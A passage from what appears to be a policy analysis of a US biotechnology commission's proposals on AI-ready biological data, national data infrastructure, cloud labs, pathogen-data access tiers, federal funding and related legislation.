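The laboratory's director would also have little power over other agencies. The bill lets the director make data-sharing agreements with them but doesn't require them to agree. The director would have to work with the National Library of Medicine, which runs NCBI, but the library would have no duty to cooperate in return. If an agency refused to share its data, the director could only raise the matter with Congress in the annual report.

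Twelve organizations endorsed the bill, according to Clarksville Now's *Van Epps, Auchincloss and Young launch effort to create biological data resource*. They include FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, and the American Type Culture Collection, which keeps and distributes cells and microbes. In August 2026, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the bill tracker of the physics organization AIP, listed no action on the Senate bill after its introduction.

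### A standard for AI-ready data

Connecting databases achieves little if their contents don't fit together. In recommendation 4.1b, the commission asks Congress to have NIST define "AI-ready" biological data. The definition would have at least six conditions:

1. The data are compatible with the WOBD.
2. Software can retrieve them through an application programming interface (API) within one year of collection.
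3. They come with machine-readable metadata, meaning a description of the data that lets others reuse them.
4. Researchers can normalize them, or put them on a common scale, to combine them with other datasets.
5. They include all the experiment's controls and outputs.
6. They are available in raw, unprocessed form.

NIST would spend two years writing the definition and checking that it didn't overburden researchers. Over the next three years it would put the requirement fully into effect, hire dedicated staff, help researchers comply and complete its cybersecurity rules. NIST already leads the Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which produces well-studied human genomes that laboratories can use as a reference. Under the commission's plan, NIST would also write standards for biomanufacturing and biosafety.

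To make the standard binding, the commission would change the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. The requirement would apply only to datasets above size thresholds that NIST would set, and agencies could grant exemptions case by case.

This rulebook is an odd choice because it governs contracts, while the government pays for most university research through grants, which have their own rules. The commission does want NIST to coordinate with the agencies that fund research, and those agencies could add the standard to their grant terms. Unless they do, a university laboratory working under a grant would not have to produce AI-ready data, even if a company doing the same experiments under contract would.

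The one-year deadline may be unpopular too. The year starts when researchers collect the data, and many projects take longer than that to reach publication. A laboratory might have to give its competitors the data before it finished analyzing them.

### One dataset, from laboratory to model

To see what the standard and the WOBD would do together, suppose a laboratory has a federal contract to find enzymes that break down plant waste at high temperatures. It makes 20,000 variants of one enzyme and measures how active each one is at 70°C.

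1. **Recording.** For each variant, the laboratory saves its genetic sequence and the raw reading from the instrument. It also saves two controls, the reading for the original enzyme and the reading with no enzyme at all.
2. **Labeling.** It adds metadata in NIST's format, including the temperature, the instrument and the units.
3. **Connecting.** Within a year, it makes the dataset available through an API and connects it to the WOBD. The enzyme comes from a soil microbe, so access is open. If a company had contributed details of its manufacturing process, that part might need controls.
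4. **Combining.** A researcher elsewhere searches for heat-tolerant enzymes and finds this dataset along with one from a second laboratory, which used a different instrument.
5. **Training.** The researcher trains a model to predict activity from sequence, but holds back some of the variants. The model's predictions for those show whether it has learned anything general.

The fourth step is the one that now takes months, and it depends on the controls. Say the first laboratory's instrument reads 1,200 for one variant, 800 for the original enzyme and 400 with no enzyme. The second laboratory's instrument reads 45, 30 and 15 for the same three things. The raw numbers look unrelated. The researcher can put them on a common scale by subtracting the no-enzyme reading and dividing by the result for the original:

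(1,200 − 400) ÷ (800 − 400) = 2

(45 − 15) ÷ (30 − 15) = 2

Both laboratories found that the variant is twice as active as the original. If they had published only the ratio of the first two readings, both would have reported 1.5, and nobody could have corrected that figure without the control.

In real datasets, two laboratories may have tested their enzymes on different plant material, and no formatting standard can make those results comparable. With good metadata, a researcher would at least know not to combine them.

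### New data from public lands and automated laboratories

The other two proposals in section 4.1 would create new data. Under recommendation 4.1c, the Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of organisms on public land, in three phases:

1. Five national parks, which Interior would choose by competition, over two years. Each would need an inventory of its species, a plan for collecting and sequencing samples, scientific questions particular to the park, and plans for education and for work with local public universities.
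2. Twenty more national parks.
3. Other federal land, including land run by the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Forest Service.

Interior would put the results in the WOBD and would have to consult local communities and the Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs at every step.

The commission points to organisms in extreme places, such as Yellowstone's hot springs, and compares the project with the discovery of penicillin. But Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he saw what a mold did to the bacteria around it. He would have learned much less from its genome alone. Sequences from many species do help some models, including AlphaFold, which compares a protein with its relatives in other organisms. The project would make the data much more varied but add few measurements of what the genes do.

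A Senate bill from July 2026 comes a little closer to that. Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026) describes a DOE pilot program that would collect samples from unusual places, such as those with extreme conditions or a high risk of destruction. DOE would sequence the genomes and catalog metabolites, the small molecules that living things make and use. Some could be useful as drugs.

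The commission recommends measuring function through a network of cloud labs run by the National Science Foundation (NSF) (recommendation 4.1d). A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that scientists program and control remotely, usually for a fee. NSF would first assess the country's existing cloud labs and plan the network, then pay for at least two new labs and later at least three more. The enzyme laboratory in the example could send its 20,000 variants to one of these labs instead of buying its own robots.

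Automated laboratories suit AI because robots repeat a procedure the same way each time and record every step. The commission distinguishes cloud labs from autonomous or "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI also plans the experiments and decides what to try next. A cloud lab needs a person to plan and choose experiments, though that person could use an AI agent.

That raises a safety problem that recommendation 4.1d doesn't address. NSF would be paying for the kind of laboratory that the National Academies committee warned might make dangerous designs easier to build and test. It would make sense to require these laboratories to check their customers and experiments, much as DNA suppliers check orders, but the commission doesn't ask for this.

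### Centers for Biotechnology and the research challenges

Recommendation 4.3a would create six Centers for Biotechnology inside the National Laboratories, each with its own subject. The laboratories would compete to host them. DOE already has four Bioenergy Research Centers, but the commission thinks such centers concentrate on early research for a narrow mission and do too little to turn it into products. The new centers would take on large projects that might fail, and would give researchers from universities and industry access to supercomputers and advanced instruments.

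They would support two "grand research challenges", one to make biology predictable enough to engineer and one to make biomanufacturing easier to scale up. In Appendix D, the commission divides the first into four problems:

- working out how an organism's genes produce its physical traits
- editing genes more precisely, without unintended effects
- building a "digital twin" of a cell, a computer model that predicts what the real cell will do
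- finding early signs that a biological process will work at industrial scale

AI would contribute most to the first and third. The appendix also lists smaller research topics, including automated instruments that collect standardized data, safer AI tools for biology, and language models trained on DNA or protein sequences.

The commission would pay for some of this work by results. Every selected team would get basic funding, teams that reached set milestones would get more, and a team that solved the problem would win a large award. This approach needs a clear test of success. Protein structure prediction has had one since 1994, a regular contest in which teams predict unpublished structures, and AlphaFold proved itself there. "Making biology predictably engineerable" has no such test, and the commission leaves program managers to write the milestones. A digital twin would be easier to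 judge, because researchers could change something in a real cell and check whether the model predicted the result.

### What became of the 2024 options

In the fourth white paper, NSCEB staff had suggested four kinds of infrastructure for AIxBio.

| Option | What became of it in chapter 4 of the final report |
|---|---|
| A central office that would require agencies to collect, manage and share biological data | Divided between DOE, which would run the WOBD, and NIST, which would write the standard |
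| A powerful DOE computing cluster used only for AIxBio | No dedicated cluster, though the new centers would offer access to supercomputers |
| A biology pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an NSF program that gives researchers computing power, data and models | No separate pilot |
| A national network of cloud labs, under agencies such as NSF and DOE | Kept, with NSF in charge |

The biggest loss is authority, because the data office in the white paper could have told agencies what to do, while a National Laboratory would have to persuade them. DOE has the computers and the experience of running large shared facilities, so it is a sensible place to build the system, but it is poorly placed to tell NIH how to manage its data.

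The commission also moved its emphasis from computing to data. That is reasonable if data are the scarcer input, and a dataset stays useful for longer than a computer. But a university group with excellent data still needs computing power to train its model. The 2026 bill partly restores the third option by requiring the WOBD's director to work with the National AI Research Resource, so that researchers could use the data with the resource's AI tools.

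### What agencies have started without a new law

On October 7, 2026, DOE and NIH joined the Virtual Biology Initiative, which resembles the WOBD in several ways. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces $1.8 billion for the initiative, which aims to produce open, AI-ready data on how cells respond to drugs and other interventions. Biohub is a research organization that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded. The partners plan shared standards, common identifiers and "a single point of access", almost the commission's own phrase. They want to build what the commission calls a digital twin of the cell.

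Only part of the headline sum is new money. DOE will spend more than $500 million over five years, Biohub had already committed $500 million in April, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together provide $300 million. The remaining $500 million or so appears to be past government spending on data that NIH will now contribute. Without it, the total is about $1.3 billion, still more than twice what the WOBD bill would authorize.

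NIH will combine its existing datasets and work with Biohub to standardize them for training models (NIH, 2026). This is much of what the commission wanted from a national data system, at least for human cells, but it does much less for farming and biomanufacturing. In July, DOE chose 278 projects for possible funding under its Genesis Mission, a program for AI in science. Biomass Magazine's *DOE funds AI-driven research projects, including those focused on biotechnology* reports that several concern bioenergy.

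The March 2026 bills on AI-ready data were also before Congress. Congress has legislated on DoD's own biological data separately, in the defense acts.

The new initiative differs from the WOBD bill on who may use the data. Biohub offers its data to "the global scientific community", while the bill would limit adversaries' access. DOE might pay for both systems, with different rules for similar data.

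### Keeping data from China

Openness is the default in American policy. Researchers share most data from federally funded basic research, and people of any nationality can use GenBank, NCBI's public collection of genetic sequences, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* notes. China has been moving away from openness, and its proposed rules would require scientists to deposit genetic data in a state-run gene bank before disclosing them abroad. Chinese companies also collect data overseas, and the genomics company BGI sells prenatal tests in 52 countries.

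The commission objects to this imbalance. NSCEB's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* warns that China could use genetic data to identify people and learn which diseases they are prone to, and could combine the data with AI for military research. Recommendation 4.2a is fairly modest, though. Under it, Congress would oversee two measures from 2024, executive order 14117 on bulk sensitive data and a law that restricts sales by data brokers, and add new powers if they prove too weak.

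The Justice Department's rule under the executive order took effect on April 8, 2025, the day the commission published its final report. It covers China, Russia, Cuba, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea, according to Yang's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies* (2025). The rule is especially strict about human genetic and other molecular data. According to *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, added security measures can make some transfers of health or financial data legal, but not transfers of bulk genetic data. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt these transfers either.

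That strictness makes sense because a genome can identify its owner without a name attached. Other data may turn out to do the same. The commission gives the example of data on gut microbes, which seemed harmless until researchers found that a person's microbes could be used to identify them.

The rule also has drawbacks. In testimony to a congressional advisory body, Edward You (2026) pointed out that China often gets American health data lawfully, through research partnerships and clinical trials that benefit both countries. He also thinks these exchanges may give China a lasting advantage, as more of biotechnology's value comes from accumulated clinical data. If he is right on both points, any rule that prevents the long-term harm will also stop some useful research. The commission accepts that someone may need to check whether the current rules balance the two well.

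The case for restricting data on plants, animals and microbes is weaker. The WOBD bill would limit access for adversarial countries and for countries that don't share their own data in return, and the Energy Secretary would decide which countries those are. But much of the WOBD's data would come from open databases such as GenBank, where Chinese researchers could still download it. Closing GenBank to them would not help much, because it exchanges sequences with partner databases in Europe and Japan. The limit would matter for new data that only the WOBD held, and for the cleaned and combined versions of the rest. The sharing requirement might also exclude friendly countries whose privacy laws prevent them from sharing patient data.

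The commission lists biological data among the things that export controls can't easily contain. Yves Moreau (2026) makes a similar point in a statement to the commission, arguing that biotechnology research now relies mainly on data, which are far easier to copy than the specialized equipment that the computer chip industry depends on.

### Restricting the most dangerous pathogen data

The commission defines "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group. By that definition, measurements showing which mutations make a virus spread faster are not sensitive. In NSCEB's *Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* (2024), the commission's staff wrote that someone could use data on pathogens to engineer more harmful ones. But the final report's only examples of sensitive non-human data are trade secrets.

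Bloomfield and colleagues want controls on a narrow set of pathogen data, whatever the nationality of the user. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Users prove their identity |
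| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they bring their software to the data and can take out only checked results. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which takes far more computing power.

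An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would also apply to privately funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would cover only new data and would not apply to a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

The extra training of Evo 2 is the best argument for this approach, because it restored much of the knowledge that the developers had kept out. If the data are public, leaving them out of a model protects only against people who can't or won't do the extra training. But the proposal is limited, because the virus sequences used in that experiment are already public and rules for new data won't remove them.

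The case is therefore strongest for levels 3 and 4, where data are scarce and expensive to produce. Even there, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do before it can design more dangerous ones. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the measurements will achieve less.

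Scientists have good reason to worry about delay. NIH already controls access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide on a request. Similar waits for virus data could slow work on vaccines. The deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent such delays, but they would work only with enough qualified staff.

AI developers now mostly decide for themselves how to handle hazardous biological data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes developers who leave such data out of training or try to remove what a trained model has learned from it. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes a common standard, under which developers would exclude a tiny set of the most dangerous topics from training data and offer models trained on other risky research only to approved scientists.

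The commission's standard for AI-ready data calls for raw data that software can retrieve within a year, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would rather store summaries than raw sequences in their secure systems where possible. As written, the standard would make all the data it covers easier to train on, including the most dangerous measurements. NIST could avoid much of this problem by adding a risk level to the metadata it requires and exempting data at the highest levels from the rule on raw data. Congress would still have to decide who assigns the levels, and the WOBD bill reserves only one of the twelve seats on its advisory board for an expert in biosecurity research.

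## Money and coordination across government

The commission's main recommendation is that the federal government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. It also wants a new White House office to get the agencies spending that money to work toward the same goals.

### Where the $15 billion would go

In Appendix H of its final report, NSCEB gives a five-year cost for each of its 49 recommendations. These total $15.142 billion, or about $3 billion a year. NSCEB warns that any smaller amount "risks hamstringing U.S. innovation", and it hopes the public money will draw in more private capital.

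| Recommendation | Who would get the money | Five-year cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3b: research challenge to make biology predictable enough to engineer | Executive Office of the President | $5 billion | 33.0% |
| 4.3a: six Centers for Biotechnology in the National Laboratories | DOE | $1.2 billion | 7.9% |
| 2.2a: Independence Investment Fund for technology start-ups | Commerce | $1.065 billion | 7.0% |
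| 4.4a: safe, secure and responsible biotechnology | Commerce | $1.04 billion | 6.9% |
| 4.1b: standards for AI-ready data | Commerce, for NIST | $890 million | 5.9% |
| 2.3a: facilities where companies can test large-scale production | DOE and Commerce | $800 million | 5.3% |
| 3.2a: commercial plants for products that DoD needs | DoD | $762 million | 5.0% |
| 4.1a: Web of Biological Data | DOE | $700 million | 4.6% |
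| 4.3c: research challenge on scaling up biomanufacturing | Executive Office of the President | $490 million | 3.2% |
| 4.1c: sequencing on public lands | Interior | $355 million | 2.3% |
| 4.1d: cloud labs | NSF | $80 million | 0.5% |
| The other 38 recommendations | Various | $2.76 billion | 18.2% |

A third of the money, $5 billion, would go to a single research challenge, which is also one of the vaguest items. The commission deliberately left open which agencies would fund which parts of it, although it suggested topics, lead agencies and yearly amounts for the much smaller challenge on scaling up.

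Sixteen of the 49 recommendations have a listed cost of zero. Some of these are cheap, such as having each agency name a senior official for biotechnology. Others have costs that don't appear in the table. For example, the commission wants to let companies deduct all their research spending immediately, which would need no appropriation but would reduce tax revenue, at least in the early years.

The table also had an error when NSCEB first published it. The items added up to $14.992 billion, just under the advertised minimum, although the printed total was already $15.142 billion. A later version includes the missing item, $150 million for an office that would analyze global competition in technology.

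### The shares for AI and for safety

The share of the money that serves AI depends on what one counts. The data system, the standards and the cloud labs, which would exist largely to supply AI models with training data, would cost $1.67 billion, or 11 percent of the total. Adding the Centers for Biotechnology, which would offer supercomputers among many other things, brings the figure to $2.87 billion, or 19 percent. Including the sequencing project and the $5 billion challenge as well raises it to 54 percent, but a lot of that money would pay for ordinary laboratory biology.

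The 11 percent figure is slightly too high, because NIST's work includes standards for factories and biosafety as well as for AI-ready data. The commission's appendices describe $640 million of this work, starting at $20 million a year and rising to $200 million a year from the third year.

The cloud labs look underfunded. The commission wants at least five new ones for $80 million, which allows no more than $16 million each over five years, even if NSF spent nothing on planning or on the existing labs. The commission says building and staffing these labs is expensive. It would spend more than four times as much on sequencing organisms from public lands.

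Recommendation 4.4a, the main item for safety and security, would receive 6.9 percent of the total. Under a looser definition, including $50 million for international norms, $200 million for intelligence on adversaries' biotechnology and $200 million for military wargames would raise the share to 9.8 percent. The commission doesn't set aside any of this money for testing AI models.

$1.04 billion over five years is about $208 million a year, enough to pay for enforcement as well as research. NIST's new duties in DNA screening depend on available funding, so even a small part of that money could help NIST carry them out.

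### Whether the government would pick winners

The commission wrote that it wanted to foster competition "without picking winners". It was anticipating the common objection that public investment in an industry lets officials choose which companies succeed, and that they often choose badly.

The Independence Investment Fund is hard to reconcile with that, because somebody would have to choose the individual start-ups it invests in. The commission proposes having a manager from outside the government run the fund, which should reduce political interference. But a private manager can also choose badly or favor companies with good connections. In the version that Representative Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, submitted to the House in June 2026, the fund would buy shares in companies and would belong to the Treasury instead of Commerce, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27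 NDAA Process*.

The commission has a better argument for why the government should invest at all. Venture capitalists will pay to develop a biotechnology product, and private equity firms will pay to expand production once it is proven, but few investors will pay for the stage in between. Buyers are also reluctant to be a new supplier's first customer, because a late delivery could delay their own production. Bankruptcies among biotechnology companies reached a ten-year high in 2023. This may reflect the funding gap, but investors may also have backed too many weak companies when capital was easy to raise.

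About $2.2 billion of the request, or 15 percent, would involve choosing companies in this way. That money would go to the fund, the plants for DoD, and the two programs in which DOE, HHS and DoD would promise to buy products. Data, standards and shared test facilities can help any company that uses them. The objection is therefore a good reason to watch the fund closely, but a weak reason to reject the whole $15 billion.

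### A coordination office in the White House

In recommendation 1.1a, the commission asks Congress to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office (NBCO) in the Executive Office of the President. It found that federal work on biotechnology was scattered among agencies with no shared plan, so nobody could see all of it or tell where two agencies were paying for the same thing.

The President would appoint the office's director, who would be the President's main adviser on biotechnology and have a small staff. The director would write a national strategy, assess what new biotechnology means for national security, give long-term guidance on research and help simplify regulation. Each year the office would send Congress a report with a summary of federal spending on biotechnology. NSF would handle the office's administration.

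The office would cost $32 million over five years, or $6.4 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of the spending it would help coordinate.

The commission would also make the director a principal assistant director at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to give them some influence over budgets. OMB prepares the President's budget request and reviews major regulations, so agencies have to take it seriously.

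Recommendation 1.2a would give the director a contact in each agency at the level of assistant secretary or equivalent. The commission found that few agencies had anyone that senior in charge of biotechnology.

### What the office could make agencies do

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bice, 2026), offered to the House in June 2026, contains the most detailed plan for the office. It would require eight agencies to take part in a National Biotechnology Initiative, and each would choose one senior official for a joint committee. The director would be one of the committee's three co-chairs, and its members would choose the other two from among themselves.

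The director could call the committee together, hire staff, sign contracts and coordinate regulation, but could use other agencies' staff and buildings only with their consent. The director could also "advise" the head of OMB on tracking and adjusting what agencies spend. This is weaker than the joint appointment the commission asked for, because the head of OMB can ignore the advice.

The office would have its greatest leverage over regulation. Suppose a company engineers a soil microbe that supplies crops with nitrogen, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture disagree about which of them should review it. The office would try to negotiate an agreement on which agency decides what, by when and with what data. If it failed, the head of OMB would have to negotiate one, then recommend and oversee any changes to the rules.

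There is no similar procedure for data or safety. The office would "coordinate" standards that make data usable by AI, and recommend ways to build security into data access. If NIH refused to connect its databases to the Web of Biological Data, the office's director could complain to OMB or the President but could not order NIH to connect them. So the office would not make up for the weak powers of the data system's director. On biosafety and biosecurity, the office would develop strategies and help agencies assess threats, but Bice's list of its functions doesn't include testing AI models.

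The choice of agencies is also odd for a plan from a national security commission. The final report lists the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Interior Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among those that should name a senior official. Bice's list of participants includes none of the four, although the proposed office would have to coordinate international partnerships and look for gaps in intelligence.

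### Whether it would duplicate existing offices

The White House already has OSTP, which wrote the 2024 framework for DNA screening, and OMB, so a skeptic could reasonably ask what a third office would add.

Bice overlaps with existing law, and its text leaves unclear whether there would be one interagency committee or two. It would amend part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which already provides for a committee of agencies on engineering biology. One passage defines the "Interagency Committee" as the one the President designates under existing law, but another gives the President 180 days to designate a committee for the new initiative.

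The commission replies that earlier attempts at coordination failed to keep pace with science outside the government, and that none put a senior official in charge of biotechnology. This is a fair answer, because a committee without a leader has trouble making decisions. But a law can create a director without ensuring that the President listens to them. If the President doesn't, the office could become another participant in the meetings it was supposed to replace.

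Congress could instead order particular agencies to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service cites H.R. 1326, a bill the House passed in March 2025 that would require DOE and the Department of Agriculture to make an agreement on joint research. This approach is cheaper and more specific, but it works only for problems that Congress already knows about.

### The competition office and two ideas from 2024

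In their fourth white paper, the commission's staff suggested a study comparing American AIxBio with adversaries' work. In its final report, the commission expanded this into recommendation 1.3a, a proposal for a permanent Office of Global Competition Analysis that would cover all critical technologies, including AI and quantum computing. The commission took the office's design from the Global Technology Leadership Act, a 2023 Senate bill that did not become law.

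The office would combine classified, public and commercial information to compare the United States with its competitors in research, commercialization and dependence on foreign suppliers. The commission would add a "strategic foresight library" to help agencies study possible futures. It would buy datasets, keep records of past exercises and run a forecasting platform for the thousands of federal scientists who work on new technologies.

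A good reason to have such an office is that it could have checked the weakest claims about Chinese spending and AI models in the commission's own report. It would need some independence, though, because officials seeking money to catch up with China have a reason to prefer findings that China is ahead.

It would cost $150 million over five years, almost five times as much as the coordination office. It has had less support in Congress, and none of the 13 biotechnology amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense bill that NSCEB lists would create it.

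Two other ideas from the white paper lost their connection to AI. NSCEB staff (2024) wanted an agency such as NIST to set up an AIxBio consortium of government, companies and universities, which would also have widened access to data and identified who was funding AIxBio research. Their models included the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, which came out of a law on quantum research. The closest equivalent in the final report is an "economic development consortium" for biotechnology in general, listed as one of the coordination office's tasks. Bice's list of the office's functions doesn't include a consortium.

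This is a loss for safety, because Hopkins and colleagues had wanted AI laboratories to have a place to discuss safety tests, and a consortium for economic development might never provide one.

The staff had also proposed an international working group on AIxBio, perhaps within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None of the commission's 49 recommendations would create one. The commission instead asked for $300 million for a State Department fund to support work with other countries on biotechnology policy, research and supply chains, and $50 million for agreements to share biological data. It also suggested more technical working groups between regulators, mainly to speed up approvals and trade. A small group of close allies might have been well suited to comparing sensitive tests of AI models, which governments are unlikely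 to discuss in a larger forum.

### The National Biotechnology Initiative Act

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, S. 1387 in the Senate and H.R. 2756 in the House, would create the coordination office and carry out several related recommendations. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would authorize about $132 million over five years. That matches the $32 million the commission wanted for the office plus the $100 million it wanted for simplifying regulation.

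Progress has been slow. The House bill had 19 sponsors by May 2026, twelve Democrats and seven Republicans. The Senate bill had only two, Young and Padilla, both commission members. The Senate health and education committee held a hearing on March 19, 2026, but the bill was still in committee on September 1, according to PolicySoup's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*, another tracker.

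The House bill has a more complicated path. PolicySoup reports that it went to five committees because it touches on science, agriculture, foreign affairs, energy and commerce, and education. It was still with them in late June.

Bice, with Khanna and others, also offered the text as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal 2027, because a proposal that might never get through five committees can become law as part of a large bill that Congress expects to pass. But any member can submit an amendment, and many amendments never get a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October.

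In early December 2026 the defense act is the Initiative's only realistic chance before the separate bills lapse in January.

### Changing how the government funds science

On November 25, 2025, the commission announced a discussion paper on federal research, the first in a series of follow-ups to its final report, according to Bergeson and Hutton. NSCEB's *The Future of Science* (2025) is a staff paper, so its proposals are not official recommendations.

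The staff's main complaint is bureaucracy. University scientists report spending over 40 percent of their time on administrative tasks. The staff want one application system for all federal science agencies, shorter forms and quick decisions on urgent projects. They would also give less weight to preliminary data, the early results applicants often need to get a grant. That requirement favors established laboratories and safe ideas.

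One of the paper's 28 proposals is to use AI in funding decisions. Agencies would build models that follow new research and suggest promising fields. Other models could scan grant proposals for possible breakthroughs, find overlapping projects and make review more efficient. Fierce Biotech's *US commission recommends federal research revamp to avoid losing global biotech edge* describes AI as a key part of the paper, though the commission's staff wanted AI to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

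Finding overlaps is the most promising use. A model could compare a proposal with thousands of existing grants, and an official could quickly check any match, so mistakes would do little harm. Spotting breakthroughs is much harder. A model trained on previously funded proposals may favor familiar ideas, which is the bias the staff want to reduce. Elsewhere in the paper, the staff suggest giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel disliked, and an AI score might make reviewers less willing to use it. Applicants would also learn to tailor their proposals to the model.

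An agency could test a model before relying on it by having it rank old proposals, using only information available at the time, and checking whether it picked successful projects better than the original reviewers did. The test would be imperfect because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have found. The staff don't propose this test.

Some of the other proposals would fix weaknesses in the commission's 2025 plan. The staff would require scientists to deposit their data, using NIST's standards, as a condition of federal funding. The requirement would include grants that the final report's rule on AI-ready data did not cover. They say most federal funding already requires researchers to deposit data, but agencies rarely enforce this and the government has nowhere to put the data. A separate fund would pay to preserve data after a grant ends, and might have saved the data from the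 two DARPA programs.

The staff also brought back some of the emphasis on computing by proposing a separate computing allowance for each project. Scientists now often have to pay for computing and data storage out of their main grant, so a laboratory that trains a large model has less money for everything else. The allowance would help those laboratories, but unless Congress adds money, agencies would have to fund fewer or smaller grants.

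The staff's proposal on open access is riskier. They suggest that AI tools built with federal money should include open-access components, with no exception for tools that could help someone design a pathogen. The organizations that replied to the commission in 2024 had asked for limits on access to those tools.

### The research cuts of 2025

BioCentury raised the most serious objection to the commission's budget, which is that the government has since frozen or cut research funding that the new money was meant to build on.

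The $15 billion makes sense only as an addition to existing budgets. The two research challenges and the Centers for Biotechnology would add $6.69 billion in research money over five years, or about $1.3 billion a year. A lasting cut of that size to biological research would cancel out the new research money, and a cut of about $3 billion a year would cancel out the whole request. A temporary freeze removes less money, but a laboratory that has laid off its staff can't simply resume work when the funding returns.

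The cuts also affect the commission's plans for regulation. It asked for $370 million to help agencies simplify their rules and prepare for new kinds of products. That work needs experienced reviewers, and the cuts reached the Food and Drug Administration too.

The commission has not really answered this objection. In the November 2025 paper, its staff wrote that American research funding "stagnates" and that continued support for basic research is essential, but they did not discuss the cuts. The omission may have been tactful, since the commission needs Republican votes and the President's signature.

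Their proposals partly answer this, because they could help the government get more from the money it still spends. If reforms reduced administrative work from 40 to 30 percent of a scientist's time, the time left for everything else would rise from 60 to 70 percent, an increase of about a sixth. That would be a large gain at little cost and could make up for a modest funding cut, but it would not help a scientist who had lost a grant altogether.

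### What Congress has paid for

The commission measures its success by counting legislative provisions. As of May 1, 2026, NSCEB (2026) counted 26 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations in full or in part, and 35 recommendations on which at least one chamber had taken bipartisan action. It gave no dollar figure. A third of the recommendations have a listed cost of zero, so Congress could adopt many of them without spending money.

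Some of the commission's recommendations have needed little new money. For example, it asked Congress to have the US International Trade Commission carry out a $10 million investigation into whether China was selling biotechnology products at unfairly low prices. The trade commission had started an investigation by May 2026.

The House Appropriations Committee put 16 biotechnology provisions into its bills and reports for fiscal 2027. The ones that NSCEB highlights are instructions to agencies. One would add the Secretary of Agriculture to the committee that reviews foreign investments, for cases involving farm biotechnology. Another would have the State Department work on agreements to share biological data. The commission wrongly told readers that the instructions in a committee's report have the weight of law once the bill leaves committee. Agencies usually follow such instructions to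 stay on good terms with the people who set their budgets, but they aren't legally required to.

Congress had not settled the science budgets for fiscal 2027 when the fiscal year began in October. Senate appropriators were still releasing their bills in mid-November, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), a newsletter for biologists. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for a group of agencies that includes NSF and the Commerce Department. That total covers programs ranging from the census to the space program.

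By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not created the coordination office or the Web of Biological Data, so neither had its own budget. The largest federal commitment to the commission's AI agenda was DOE's contribution to the Virtual Biology Initiative, which is over two thirds of the amount the commission wanted for its data system. DOE could promise this money without a new law, but it will need Congress to keep funding the contribution each year.

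## What entered the defense authorization acts

While the civilian bills were still in committee, several of the commission's ideas became law in the defense authorization acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026. Most apply only to DoD. The main exception restricts the use of Chinese biotechnology suppliers across the federal government.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, counted 17 biotechnology provisions in that act. On June 1, 2026, NSCEB still counted 26 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations. Some of the 17 may not be among the 26, because Congress also legislates on biotechnology for its own reasons, but the defense acts probably account for most of the 26.

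### What the commission wanted from DoD

In the executive summary of its final report, NSCEB warns of genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers" with "fused human and artificial intelligence". In Chapter 3, on defense, the commission wants DoD to define principles for the ethical use of biotechnology, adopt it across the armed forces, and stop adversaries from using American biotechnology against the United States and its allies.

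The chapter's largest item is money for commercial facilities that would make products DoD needs. The commission also wants DoD to promise to buy these products, which would reassure investors, and to include biotechnology in its wargames.

Of the two AI provisions that entered the defense authorization acts, one began in the staff's 2024 white papers and the other in the final report's chapter on innovation.

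### The AI and biotechnology sandbox

In the fourth white paper, NSCEB staff suggested that DoD set up an "AI and biotechnology sandbox", a partnership with private organizations to develop and demonstrate near-term military uses of AI in biotechnology. This is a looser use of the term than in computing, where a sandbox is usually an isolated system for trying out software without damaging anything else. The staff took the idea from a bill on quantum computing.

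In May 2024, according to Legilist, the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for technology proposed a section 221 for the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act. The section would have given the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering a year to plan a secure computing and data storage system for testing AI models trained on biological data. Ro Khanna, one of the commissioners, was the subcommittee's senior Democrat.

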